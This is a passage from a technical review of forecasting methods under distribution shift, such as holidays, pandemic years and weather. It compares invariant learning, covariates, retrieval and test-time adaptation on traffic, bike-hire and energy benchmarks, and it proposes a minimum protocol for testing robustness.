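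However, an operator would have to choose the dropout rate before the later year began. Dropout slightly reduced accuracy in the training year, so an operator using ordinary validation would tend to choose little or none of it. The experiment shows that a useful rate exists, but not how to find it in advance.

The later year is also atypical. The benchmark's summary table lists it as 2020 for four of the six datasets (bike hire, speeds, service requests and pedestrians), although the paper elsewhere dates the bike data to 2013 and 2014. The New York speed test covers 13 to 31 May 2020, during pandemic restrictions. New York service requests fell 28 percent from 2019 to 2020. In Zurich, the daily pattern of pedestrian counts stayed fairly stable, but the relationships between places changed, probably in part because more people worked from home.

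For these datasets, the benchmark measures how well forecasters performed during a pandemic more than how their accuracy changes in a normal year. The pandemic did not always make forecasting harder. Wang, Chen and colleagues write that every model lost accuracy in the later year, but the three networks without location information were more accurate on New York speeds in 2020 than in 2019, perhaps because roads were emptier. The benchmark has no baseline as simple as repeating last week's value, so it cannot clearly separate a harder forecasting task from a loss of model skill. Each result is also an average of only two training runs.

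### Results with constant ratios

ST-OOD separately compares three methods designed for robustness, CaST, CauSTG and STONE. CaST uses a codebook of environments, while CauSTG searches for trained weights that remain stable across environments. According to *Learning with Calibration* (2025), STONE builds graphs of which places and times resemble one another and perturbs them in training to prepare the model for new environments. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly do worse than STID, and that STONE generalizes mainly by fitting the training data less closely.

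The table below divides the MAE of CauSTG and STONE by that of CaST on the same data, and it shows an odd pattern in the results behind this conclusion.

| Dataset | CauSTG / CaST, same year | CauSTG / CaST, later year | STONE / CaST, same year | STONE / CaST, later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York service requests | 1.098 | 1.097 | 0.752 | 0.791 |
| Chicago bike hire | 1.096 | 1.098 | 0.753 | 0.791 |
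| California traffic flow | 1.097 | 1.098 | 0.752 | 0.793 |
| Zurich pedestrians | 1.097 | 1.098 | 0.752 | 0.792 |
| New York traffic speeds | 1.098 | 1.098 | 0.752 | 0.792 |
| Chicago taxis | 1.097 | 1.098 | 0.752 | 0.792 |

Each column is constant to within about a quarter of a percent, roughly the variation that rounding the published figures would produce. The ratios are the same for RMSE, but the percentage errors vary somewhat more.

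Independent training runs should not produce such constant ratios. The datasets cover different quantities in different cities, and random variation between runs usually changes errors by more than a quarter of a percent. For comparison, removing STID's location embeddings multiplies its MAE by 0.44 to 1.13 in the later year. The published numbers do not explain the constant ratios. Without an explanation or the original run records, the comparison cannot be used as evidence for or against any of the three methods. The results for the thirteen ordinary networks show no such pattern, so this problem does not affect them.

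### Other retests of robustness methods

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also tested CauSTG and IRM in *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting*. They used four existing traffic-forecasting networks and five Californian datasets, in 20 combinations. For each combination, they adapted the trained network to the last two weeks of its training period, using ordinary fine-tuning (continuing to train it on those two weeks), CauSTG or IRM. They also tested their own method, SimpleST, which leaves the network unchanged and trains a small extra one to adjust its inputs.

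Plain fine-tuning had a lower MAE than CauSTG in 17 of the 20 combinations and a lower MAE than IRM in all 20, though its lead over IRM was below 1 percent in 14 of them. On four of the five datasets, the AGCRN network was less accurate when adapted with CauSTG than when left unadapted. CauSTG was also often much slower than fine-tuning. On one dataset, adapting AGCRN took 214 minutes with CauSTG and 19 with fine-tuning.

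Zhang and colleagues suggest that two weeks of data may be too little to train CauSTG's many parameters. If so, the test is weaker evidence of how CauSTG performs with ample data. They were also promoting a competing method, SimpleST, which had a lower MAE than fine-tuning in 19 of the 20 combinations. The test data are the last fifth of each dataset, with no separate scores for unusual conditions. The results therefore weaken the case for adding these methods routinely, but they don't show how well the methods would work during a snowstorm, for example.

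The forecasting task in WOODS addresses holidays more directly. It covers 13 years of half-hourly electricity demand in five Australian states. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues divided the data into 13 environments, one for each month and one for seven public holidays together, and trained on all of them. The forecaster received the day of the year, which identifies Christmas but not Easter, and had no holiday flag. The table gives the RMSE.

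| Method | Average over environments | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, every environment weighted equally | 232 | 397 |
| ERM, ordinary weights | 228 | 410 |
| V-REx | 238 | 415 |
| GroupDRO | 237 | 409 |

Neither V-REx nor GroupDRO improved on equally weighted ERM, even in the worst environment, which GroupDRO is meant to improve. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues do not name that environment, so it may not be the holidays. They left out IRM because they saw no way to adapt it to forecasting without major changes. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues later included a version of IRM in their comparison with FOIL.

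Equal weights seem to help a little in the worst environment, but that depends on how the model is selected. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose settings by the worst environment's validation error rather than average validation error, ordinary weights gave lower error both on average (235 versus 247) and in the worst environment (396 versus 404). Differences of a few percent in such a test are too small to show which method is better.

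The results in *VaryST* suggest that using recent data may work better than seeking invariance. The test covered more years than ST-OOD, all before the pandemic. The forecasters trained on Californian traffic from 2011 and forecast each year from 2012 to 2017 without retraining. VaryST, which adjusts its forecasts to a long stretch of current observations, had an MAE 16 to 22 percent lower than STOP, the strongest competitor on this task. STOP seeks invariant features by training for difficult distributions, much as GroupDRO does. The two networks also differ in other ways, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

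### Better linear baselines

A method can also look robust because its competitors are weak. In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) reran simple linear models on nine common benchmarks, tuning them more carefully than earlier comparisons had. They fitted each location separately, so these models, unlike graph networks, used no information from neighboring places.

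On weekly chickenpox cases, an ARIMA model with terms for the yearly cycle had an MSE of 0.728, while the best of three graph networks had 0.779. Without the yearly terms, ARIMA's MSE was 0.827, so its lead came from seasonal information, which most of the graph networks did not receive. When Martin and colleagues gave one of the graph networks the ARIMA model's forecast and past errors, its MSE fell to 0.722. The links between places therefore added very little once the model had seasonal information.

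Graph networks were still clearly more accurate than linear models on road traffic. The table compares the mean absolute error (MAE) of a linear model that uses the last 12 readings, the same model with time-of-day terms, and Graph WaveNet, using its published results.

| Dataset | Linear | Linear with time of day | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles speeds | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.03 |
| Bay Area speeds | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.59 |
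| PEMS03 flow | 21.60 | 17.08 | 14.59 |
| PEMS04 flow | 27.79 | 22.01 | 18.80 |
| PEMS07 flow | 31.54 | 24.52 | 20.44 |
| PEMS08 flow | 22.42 | 17.90 | 14.67 |

Adding the time of day closed about 60 percent of the gap on the four flow datasets and about 30 percent on the two speed datasets. The linear models remained 17 to 30 percent behind Graph WaveNet. On daily views of Wikipedia pages about mathematics, the best linear model's MSE was 9 percent higher than Graph WaveNet's.

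All of these tests use ordinary chronological splits, so they do not measure robustness to a change of context. They do show that the choice of baseline matters when measuring it. A paper that compared a graph network only with the first linear model in the table would greatly overstate the network's skill, and would then misjudge how much of that skill remains during a holiday or a lockdown.

The audit also found that a widely used software library supplies the chickenpox data as week-to-week changes instead of case counts. For 12 of the 13 models Martin and colleagues examined, the relative gap between training and test error was larger on the changes than on the counts. A reader could easily mistake the larger gap for a weakness in the models.

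### A minimum protocol

These problems suggest five requirements for a test of robustness to context:

1. Report the error for each regime, with the number of separate days or events behind it. One snowy day recorded by a thousand sensors is still one snowy day. If the claim concerns contexts absent from training, withhold the regime and keep the number of training examples fixed.
2. Run simple baselines on the same days and with the same information. Last week's value, an average for the hour and day type, and a tuned linear model cover most cases. If the new method receives a holiday flag or weather data, the linear model should too.
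3. Report the error in familiar conditions next to the error in changed ones. The percentage by which a model deteriorates is not enough, because a model that is poor everywhere can deteriorate very little.
4. Choose all settings before using the test data, and state the rule. The choice can draw on an earlier unusual period, provided that the final test uses a different one.
5. Repeat the training, and measure the uncertainty from the test days separately. With two runs and roughly normal variation, a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean error extends about nine standard deviations either way, using the standard deviation estimated from those runs. With five runs it extends about 1.2. More runs do not add more holidays, so the test also needs several years or places, and resampling should use whole days or events instead of individual readings.

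## When should a forecaster use the context instead of removing its influence?

In the example with advance bookings, invariant risk minimization (IRM) discarded the bookings because their best weight was 0.91 in one environment and 0.67 in the other. A forecaster that receives the environment as an input can use the right weight in each. If v is the variance of the noise in bookings, its mean squared error (MSE) is then

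v / (1 + v)

This stays below 1.00, the MSE of a forecaster that ignores bookings, however large v is. If v rises to 10, for example, the MSE is 0.91. So an unstable relationship is still informative if another input shows how it has changed.

The law of total variance gives the general result:

Var(Y|X) = E[ Var(Y|X,C) | X ] + Var( E[Y|X,C] | X )

The left side is the lowest MSE a forecaster can reach using only X. The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the forecaster also received the context C, and the second is the part that the context removes. For the bike station with 50 morning trips, the left side was 256, and giving the forecaster the day type removed all of it. The second term is never negative, so an extra input cannot raise the lowest achievable error. A real forecaster may still get worse, because it must learn the effect of each context from limited data.

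### The cost of treating contexts separately

Chen and colleagues calculated this cost for linear models. Suppose the data fall into K contexts, each with its own d coefficients, and the noise has variance σ². Summed over the data, the expected squared error exceeds its minimum by

B + σ²d for one shared model

Kσ²d for a separate model in each context

B measures how far the shared coefficients are from the right ones for each context. Separate models are better when B exceeds (K − 1)σ²d.

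Suppose a sample has ten mornings with 50 trips each, eight on rainy workdays and two on holidays, and the evening counts have a standard deviation of 20 trips. The shared forecast of 68 is 8 trips off on the workdays and 32 off on the holidays, so B = 8 × 8² + 2 × 32² = 2,560. Splitting the data adds an expected squared error of only 400, so it is better even with two holidays. If holidays brought 65 evening trips instead of 100, B would be 40 and the shared model would be better. Collecting more mornings increases B but not the error added by splitting, so a context needs either a large effect or many examples to justify a separate forecast. Large effects may be why holiday flags help so much although holidays are few.

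### Choosing inputs by environment

Often nobody records whatever makes an input unreliable. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* presents a method for this situation, EACS, which decides in each environment whether to keep an unstable input. Such inputs help when some causes of the target are missing from the data, as in this example:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise with variance q

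The forecaster receives C₂ and X but not C₁, and every variance except q is 1. Adding the two inputs gives C₁ plus noise, which is a rough measurement of the missing cause. A forecast of the form C₂ + b(C₂ + X) then has

MSE = 1 + (1 − b)² + b²q

If q is 1, the best value of b is 0.5 and the MSE is 1.5, compared with 2 for C₂ alone. If b stays at 0.5 as q changes, using X still lowers the MSE until q reaches 3. A change in the average of C₁ makes X more valuable, because X moves with it.

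EACS has five steps:

1. Fit one forecaster for each candidate set of inputs, using all the training data.
2. Calculate every forecaster's error in each training environment.
3. Summarize the inputs in each environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
4. Train a selector, such as a decision tree, to pick a forecaster with low error from the summary alone.
5. In a new environment, calculate the same summary and use the forecaster that the selector picks, or a weighted average of several.

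In the example, extra noise in X raises the variance of X but not of C₂, so the selector can learn to drop X when that happens. To learn this, it needs training environments in which X became unreliable. It fails when a harmless disturbance and a harmful one produce the same summary.

The main test used 17,379 hourly records of bike hire in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and four weather measurements as inputs.

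| Method | MSE |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |
| Least squares on all four inputs | 35.08 |
| EACS | 33.78 |
| Every coefficient varies with the day's summary | 30.37 |

Invariant causal prediction keeps only inputs whose relationship with the target passes a stability test across days. No input passed in any of the five test rounds, so the method predicted the same average for every hour. EACS had 4 percent less error than least squares, and the fully flexible model had 13 percent less. The models weren't given the hour of the day, and some were trained on later dates than those in the test. The experiment is therefore better evidence for adapting to context in general than for how well EACS would forecast.

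Flexible models can make large errors when the context is unlike the training data. In a simulation based on the example above, the flexible model had an MSE of 1.81 and EACS 2.11. When the training data contained no disturbances, the flexible model did worse than EACS, with 3.45 against 2.42. Adding eight irrelevant inputs to the original setting also made it do worse than EACS. Another test used census data to predict income, treating each US state as an environment. With a fixed summary of the inputs, the flexible model's MSE in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares, because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states. A record storm could cause similar errors in a forecaster whose coefficients all depend on the weather.

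### Covariates in foundation models

When the context is recorded, the simplest remedy is to supply it as a covariate. Older forecasters need training to use a new covariate, but *Chronos-2* describes a foundation model that can use one without further training. The user supplies the target and its covariates as a group of series. Covariates with known future values, such as a holiday flag, extend over the horizon, while the target's future values are marked as missing. The network alternates between combining information across times within each series and combining information across the group at each time. This lets the model estimate the effect of past holidays from the lookback and apply it to a coming one.

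The developers trained this ability entirely on synthetic groups of series, so the model did not learn from real examples that a holiday flag usually means low electricity demand. It has to infer this from the lookback, which holds at most 8,192 values. With hourly data, that is less than a year, so the lookback does not reach the previous Christmas. A single flag for all public holidays at least lets the model use Easter as a guide, whereas a separate code for Christmas would have no past examples in the lookback. With daily data, the lookback can cover 22 years.

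Calendar information clearly helps with holidays. In Kreusel and colleagues' test, it cut the holiday errors of Chronos-2 and three other foundation models by 43 to 59 percent. Evidence on other covariates is less specific. Chronos-2's developers tested it on 100 forecasting tasks, 42 of them with covariates. Its average error was 47 percent below that of a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle, compared with 43 percent below for TiRex, which ignored covariates. They also compared Chronos-2 with and without its ability to combine series. The gains from this ability were largest on the 42 tasks with covariates and only modest on tasks with several targets but no covariates. The tasks with covariates include retail promotions and energy prices, so the results do not isolate the effect of weather. Covariates can also make forecasts worse, as recorded weather did slightly in the Iraqi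 household test.

### Testing with weather that nobody could have known

Many tests, like Zhu and colleagues' ride-hailing test, use observed weather instead of a weather forecast. To see how much this can matter, suppose that each degree of temperature changes electricity demand by 100 MW, and that temperature has a standard deviation of 4 °C around the value predicted from the other inputs. The weather forecast's error has a standard deviation of 2 °C, and everything else contributes an error of 300 MW. If these errors are independent, the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the demand forecast is as follows.

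| Weather in training | Weather when forecasting | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 500 |
| Observed | Observed | 300 |
| Observed | Forecast | 361 |
| Archived forecasts | Forecast | 349 |

In a test with observed weather, the temperature input would reduce error by 40 percent, but an operator, who has only weather forecasts, would get a 28 percent reduction. Training on archived weather forecasts instead of observations raises this to 30 percent, because the model learns to rely less on an imperfect input, responding by 80 MW per degree instead of 100. The advantage of training on forecasts grows with the horizon. If the weather forecast's error reaches 4 °C, the model trained on observations has an RMSE of 500 MW, no better than a model without weather, while the model trained on archived forecasts has an RMSE of 412 MW.

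The bike-hire test in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* has a related problem. Each day's summary covers the whole day, so a prediction for eight in the morning can depend on that afternoon's rain. Foundation models make this mistake easy to repeat. Chronos-2, for example, accepts any future values the user supplies and has no separate input for their uncertainty. A fair test needs weather forecasts issued before each forecast origin, and it should report errors by forecast horizon.

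### Covariates whose future is unknown

Many covariates, such as other exchange rates or the load on a transformer, have no published forecast. Zhao and colleagues designed ShifTS, which they presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, to learn from the future values of such covariates in training without needing them in use. It works in four steps:

1. Rescale each lookback with RevIN.
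2. In training, cut each covariate's lookback and horizon into overlapping windows and learn a weight for each window position. Remove weights below the average and add up the rest to form a new series, the surrogate. The weights are the same at all times, so patterns that help only occasionally should receive little weight.
3. Train a network to predict both the target and the surrogate from the lookback alone.
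4. Turn the predicted surrogate into a correction to the forecast, then undo the rescaling.

The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) of forecasts made with Crossformer, a neural forecaster, averaged over four horizons. The data are weekly figures for flu-like illness, exchange rates and the temperatures of two electricity transformers.

| Dataset | ERM | RevIN | IRM with RevIN | ShifTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
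| Flu-like illness | 3.705 | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.668 |
| Exchange rates | 0.819 | 0.475 | 0.481 | 0.470 |
| Transformer 1 | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| Transformer 2 | 0.937 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.194 |

As with FOIL, rescaling alone accounts for 95 to 99 percent of the improvement over empirical risk minimization (ERM). ShifTS then lowers the error by another 1 to 18 percent, whereas adding IRM to RevIN makes little difference and sometimes raises the error. On exchange rates, SAN, a different rescaling method, did better than ShifTS with an MSE of 0.415, and combining the two gave 0.407.

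Zhao and colleagues also found larger gains where the future covariates shared more information with the target, which supports their explanation of why the method works. But when ShifTS makes a forecast, it still uses only the lookback. If the lookback contains no sign of a coming holiday, the predicted surrogate cannot contain one either, so ShifTS does not replace a calendar. The tests also provide little evidence about holidays, because Zhao and colleagues left out the common electricity and traffic datasets, which they considered too regular to show much distribution shift.

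### Learning from similar past cases

A forecaster can also use context by finding earlier cases that resemble the present one. Chen and colleagues first check whether this is worthwhile. They divide a trained model's errors by context, such as the phase of the daily cycle, and calculate

δ = Σ_c (n_c/n) KL( N(μ_c, σ_c²) ‖ N(μ, σ²) )

Here n_c/n is the share of errors from context c, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, either within that context or overall. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. A high δ means the model's errors differ from one context to another.

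With evening noise of 20 trips, the score δ is 0.25 in the bike example and would be 0.005 if holidays brought only five extra trips. Chen and colleagues classed scores above about 0.0006 as strong when they grouped errors by phase, so both cases would count as strong. But ten mornings are too few to learn the smaller effect, so δ does not replace checking how many examples there are.

If δ is high, the SOLID method adjusts the model before every forecast. It takes recent examples whose outcomes are known, keeps those at a similar phase of the main cycle, and selects the ones with the most similar lookback windows. It then trains only the network's last layer on them for a few steps. Across seven forecasters and eight datasets, the average improvement was 8.7 to 15.1 percent where δ was high and 0.3 to 6.3 percent elsewhere.

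Weak forecasters often gained the most. On road traffic 96 hours ahead, SOLID lowered the MSE of the neural forecaster ETSformer from 0.599 to 0.487. The simple linear model DLinear had an MSE of 0.412 without any adjustment, lower than that of five neural forecasters after adjustment. Switching from any of those five to DLinear would have reduced the error more than calibrating them did.

SOLID assumes that similar lookbacks usually come from the same context, but this assumption fails at the bike station. A search for mornings with 50 trips returns rainy workdays and holidays in their usual proportions, so averaging what followed gives 68 again. Including the day type in the search would solve the problem.

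*When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution for cases where the context is unknown. Its forecaster, REMIND, retrieves similar past episodes and makes two forecasts. One adjusts and averages the outcomes of those episodes. The other starts from the current readings and uses their differences from the retrieved episodes as a correction. A gate weights the two forecasts by how similar the episodes are and how much their outcomes agree.

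On an energy dataset, the retrieved outcomes gave better forecasts than the current readings when the current data were close to the training data, and worse forecasts when the current data were far from it. Agreement mattered even among the third of cases with the most similar past episodes. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) for this third.

| Spread of retrieved outcomes | From retrieved outcomes | From current readings | Weight on retrieved outcomes | Combined |
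|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.38 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| Medium | 1.60 | 1.57 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| High | 1.92 | 1.83 | 0.38 | 1.78 |

The retrieved outcomes for the 50-trip mornings would have a standard deviation of at least 16 trips. A gate like this could respond to that spread, but it could not identify the day type.

REMIND's overall advantage is less certain. On the hydrological data, its MAE was 8.73, against 8.85 for STONE and 9.51 for ShifTS, and its lead over STONE is smaller than the variation between runs. On the energy data, removing either of its two forecasts or the gate raised the MAE from 1.72 to about 3, worse than all eight competing probabilistic methods. Such a large increase could mean that the reduced versions trained badly, so it is weak evidence that each part is necessary.

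Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Beyond the Closed-World Setting*, search for similar sensors instead of similar episodes. Their forecaster, VaryST, which beat STOP on later years of Californian traffic, summarizes each sensor's last 2,016 readings, or one week at five-minute intervals. It then retrieves the 64 sensors with summaries closest to the target's. The long history seems to matter more than the search. Extending it from three hours to a week lowered the MAE by 9 to 13 percent on two datasets, while increasing the number of retrieved sensors from 16 to 64 lowered it by 3 percent on one of them. On a Saturday, a week of history also includes readings from the previous Saturday, which the shorter lookbacks in the San Diego test did not reach.

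### Updating the forecaster in use

Test-time adaptation can learn from new outcomes without anyone labeling the context. *Learning with Calibration* describes a lightweight version, ST-TTC, which corrects the trained model's output and leaves the model unchanged. It splits each sensor's forecast into cycles of different lengths, sorts them into four groups, and learns how much to strengthen or shift the cycles in each group. For example, if the morning peak starts arriving late, it can move the predicted peak later. ST-TTC makes one small update from a forecast after its whole horizon has passed, so that it doesn't use outcomes an operator would not yet have.

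On six ordinary datasets, the gains were mostly below 2 percent. The largest gain came from a drastically changing energy stream, where one forecaster's MAE fell from 5.15 to 3.47. Its mean percentage error was still about 40 percent, so its forecasts remained poor. On the comparable air-quality and traffic streams, MAE fell by 1 to 5 percent. Updating on the most similar retrieved past cases instead of the latest one added almost nothing and took longer, which is a reason to test retrieval against plain updating before adopting it.

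The delay limits what adaptation can do for short events. With a one-hour horizon, a traffic forecaster can use data from a holiday morning to correct its forecasts that afternoon. A forecaster that predicts the whole next day learns from the holiday only once it is over, and then applies the correction to a working day. Adaptation is better suited to changes that last longer than the horizon. It helped during the French lockdown, for example, but not on San Diego weekends.

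### When nobody recorded the context

Supporters of invariant learning can reply that covariates don't help in contexts that nobody recorded or foresaw. If the variance of the noise in bookings jumps to 10 without warning, a forecaster that relies on bookings has an MSE of 8.27 instead of 1.00. The Alaska result supports this argument by showing how a model that adapts to context can fail badly in a context unlike any it was trained on.

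The reply holds for the first hours of an unforeseen event, but IRM and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) would also have kept bookings if bookings had been equally reliable throughout training. Invariant learning therefore protects mainly against inputs that have already proved unreliable, and an operator can also monitor those inputs for the next failure.

The better approach depends on how quickly the operator notices a break. While v is 0.1, using bookings lowers the MSE by 0.91 a day. After a break, using them raises the MSE by 7.27 a day until someone removes them, so each day of delay cancels the benefit of eight ordinary days. If breaks take two days to detect, using bookings reduces the total error as long as more than 16 ordinary days separate the breaks. An operator who cannot tolerate even two very bad forecasts might still leave bookings out.

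The table below matches remedies to contexts based on what information is available in advance and how often the context occurs in the training data.

| Context | In training data | Example | Remedy the evidence favors | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Common | Weekends | Day type as an input, or a separate forecaster for each day type | Good, mostly from traffic |
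| Known in advance | Rare | Public holidays | Holiday covariate, with similar holidays pooled | Strong for electricity load |
| Known in advance | Absent | First lockdown, once announced | Data from a place where it has already begun, then regular updates | One well-studied case |
| Forecast with error | Common | Temperature, ordinary rain | Weather forecasts as inputs, with archived forecasts in training | Sound in theory, but few tests use real forecasts |
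| Forecast with error | Rare | Snowstorms | Weather input in a simple model, pooled across places | Weak |
| Forecast with error | Absent | Record heat | A model with fixed coefficients as a fallback | A simulation and one census dataset |
| Unforeseen | Common | Road accidents | Recent readings, and similar episodes if their outcomes agree | Modest |
| Unforeseen | Rare | A sudden long road closure | Updates in use, if the event outlasts the horizon | Modest |
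| Unforeseen | Absent | A new epidemic | Updates after it starts; leave out inputs that have failed before if sudden breaks are frequent or very costly | Mixed |
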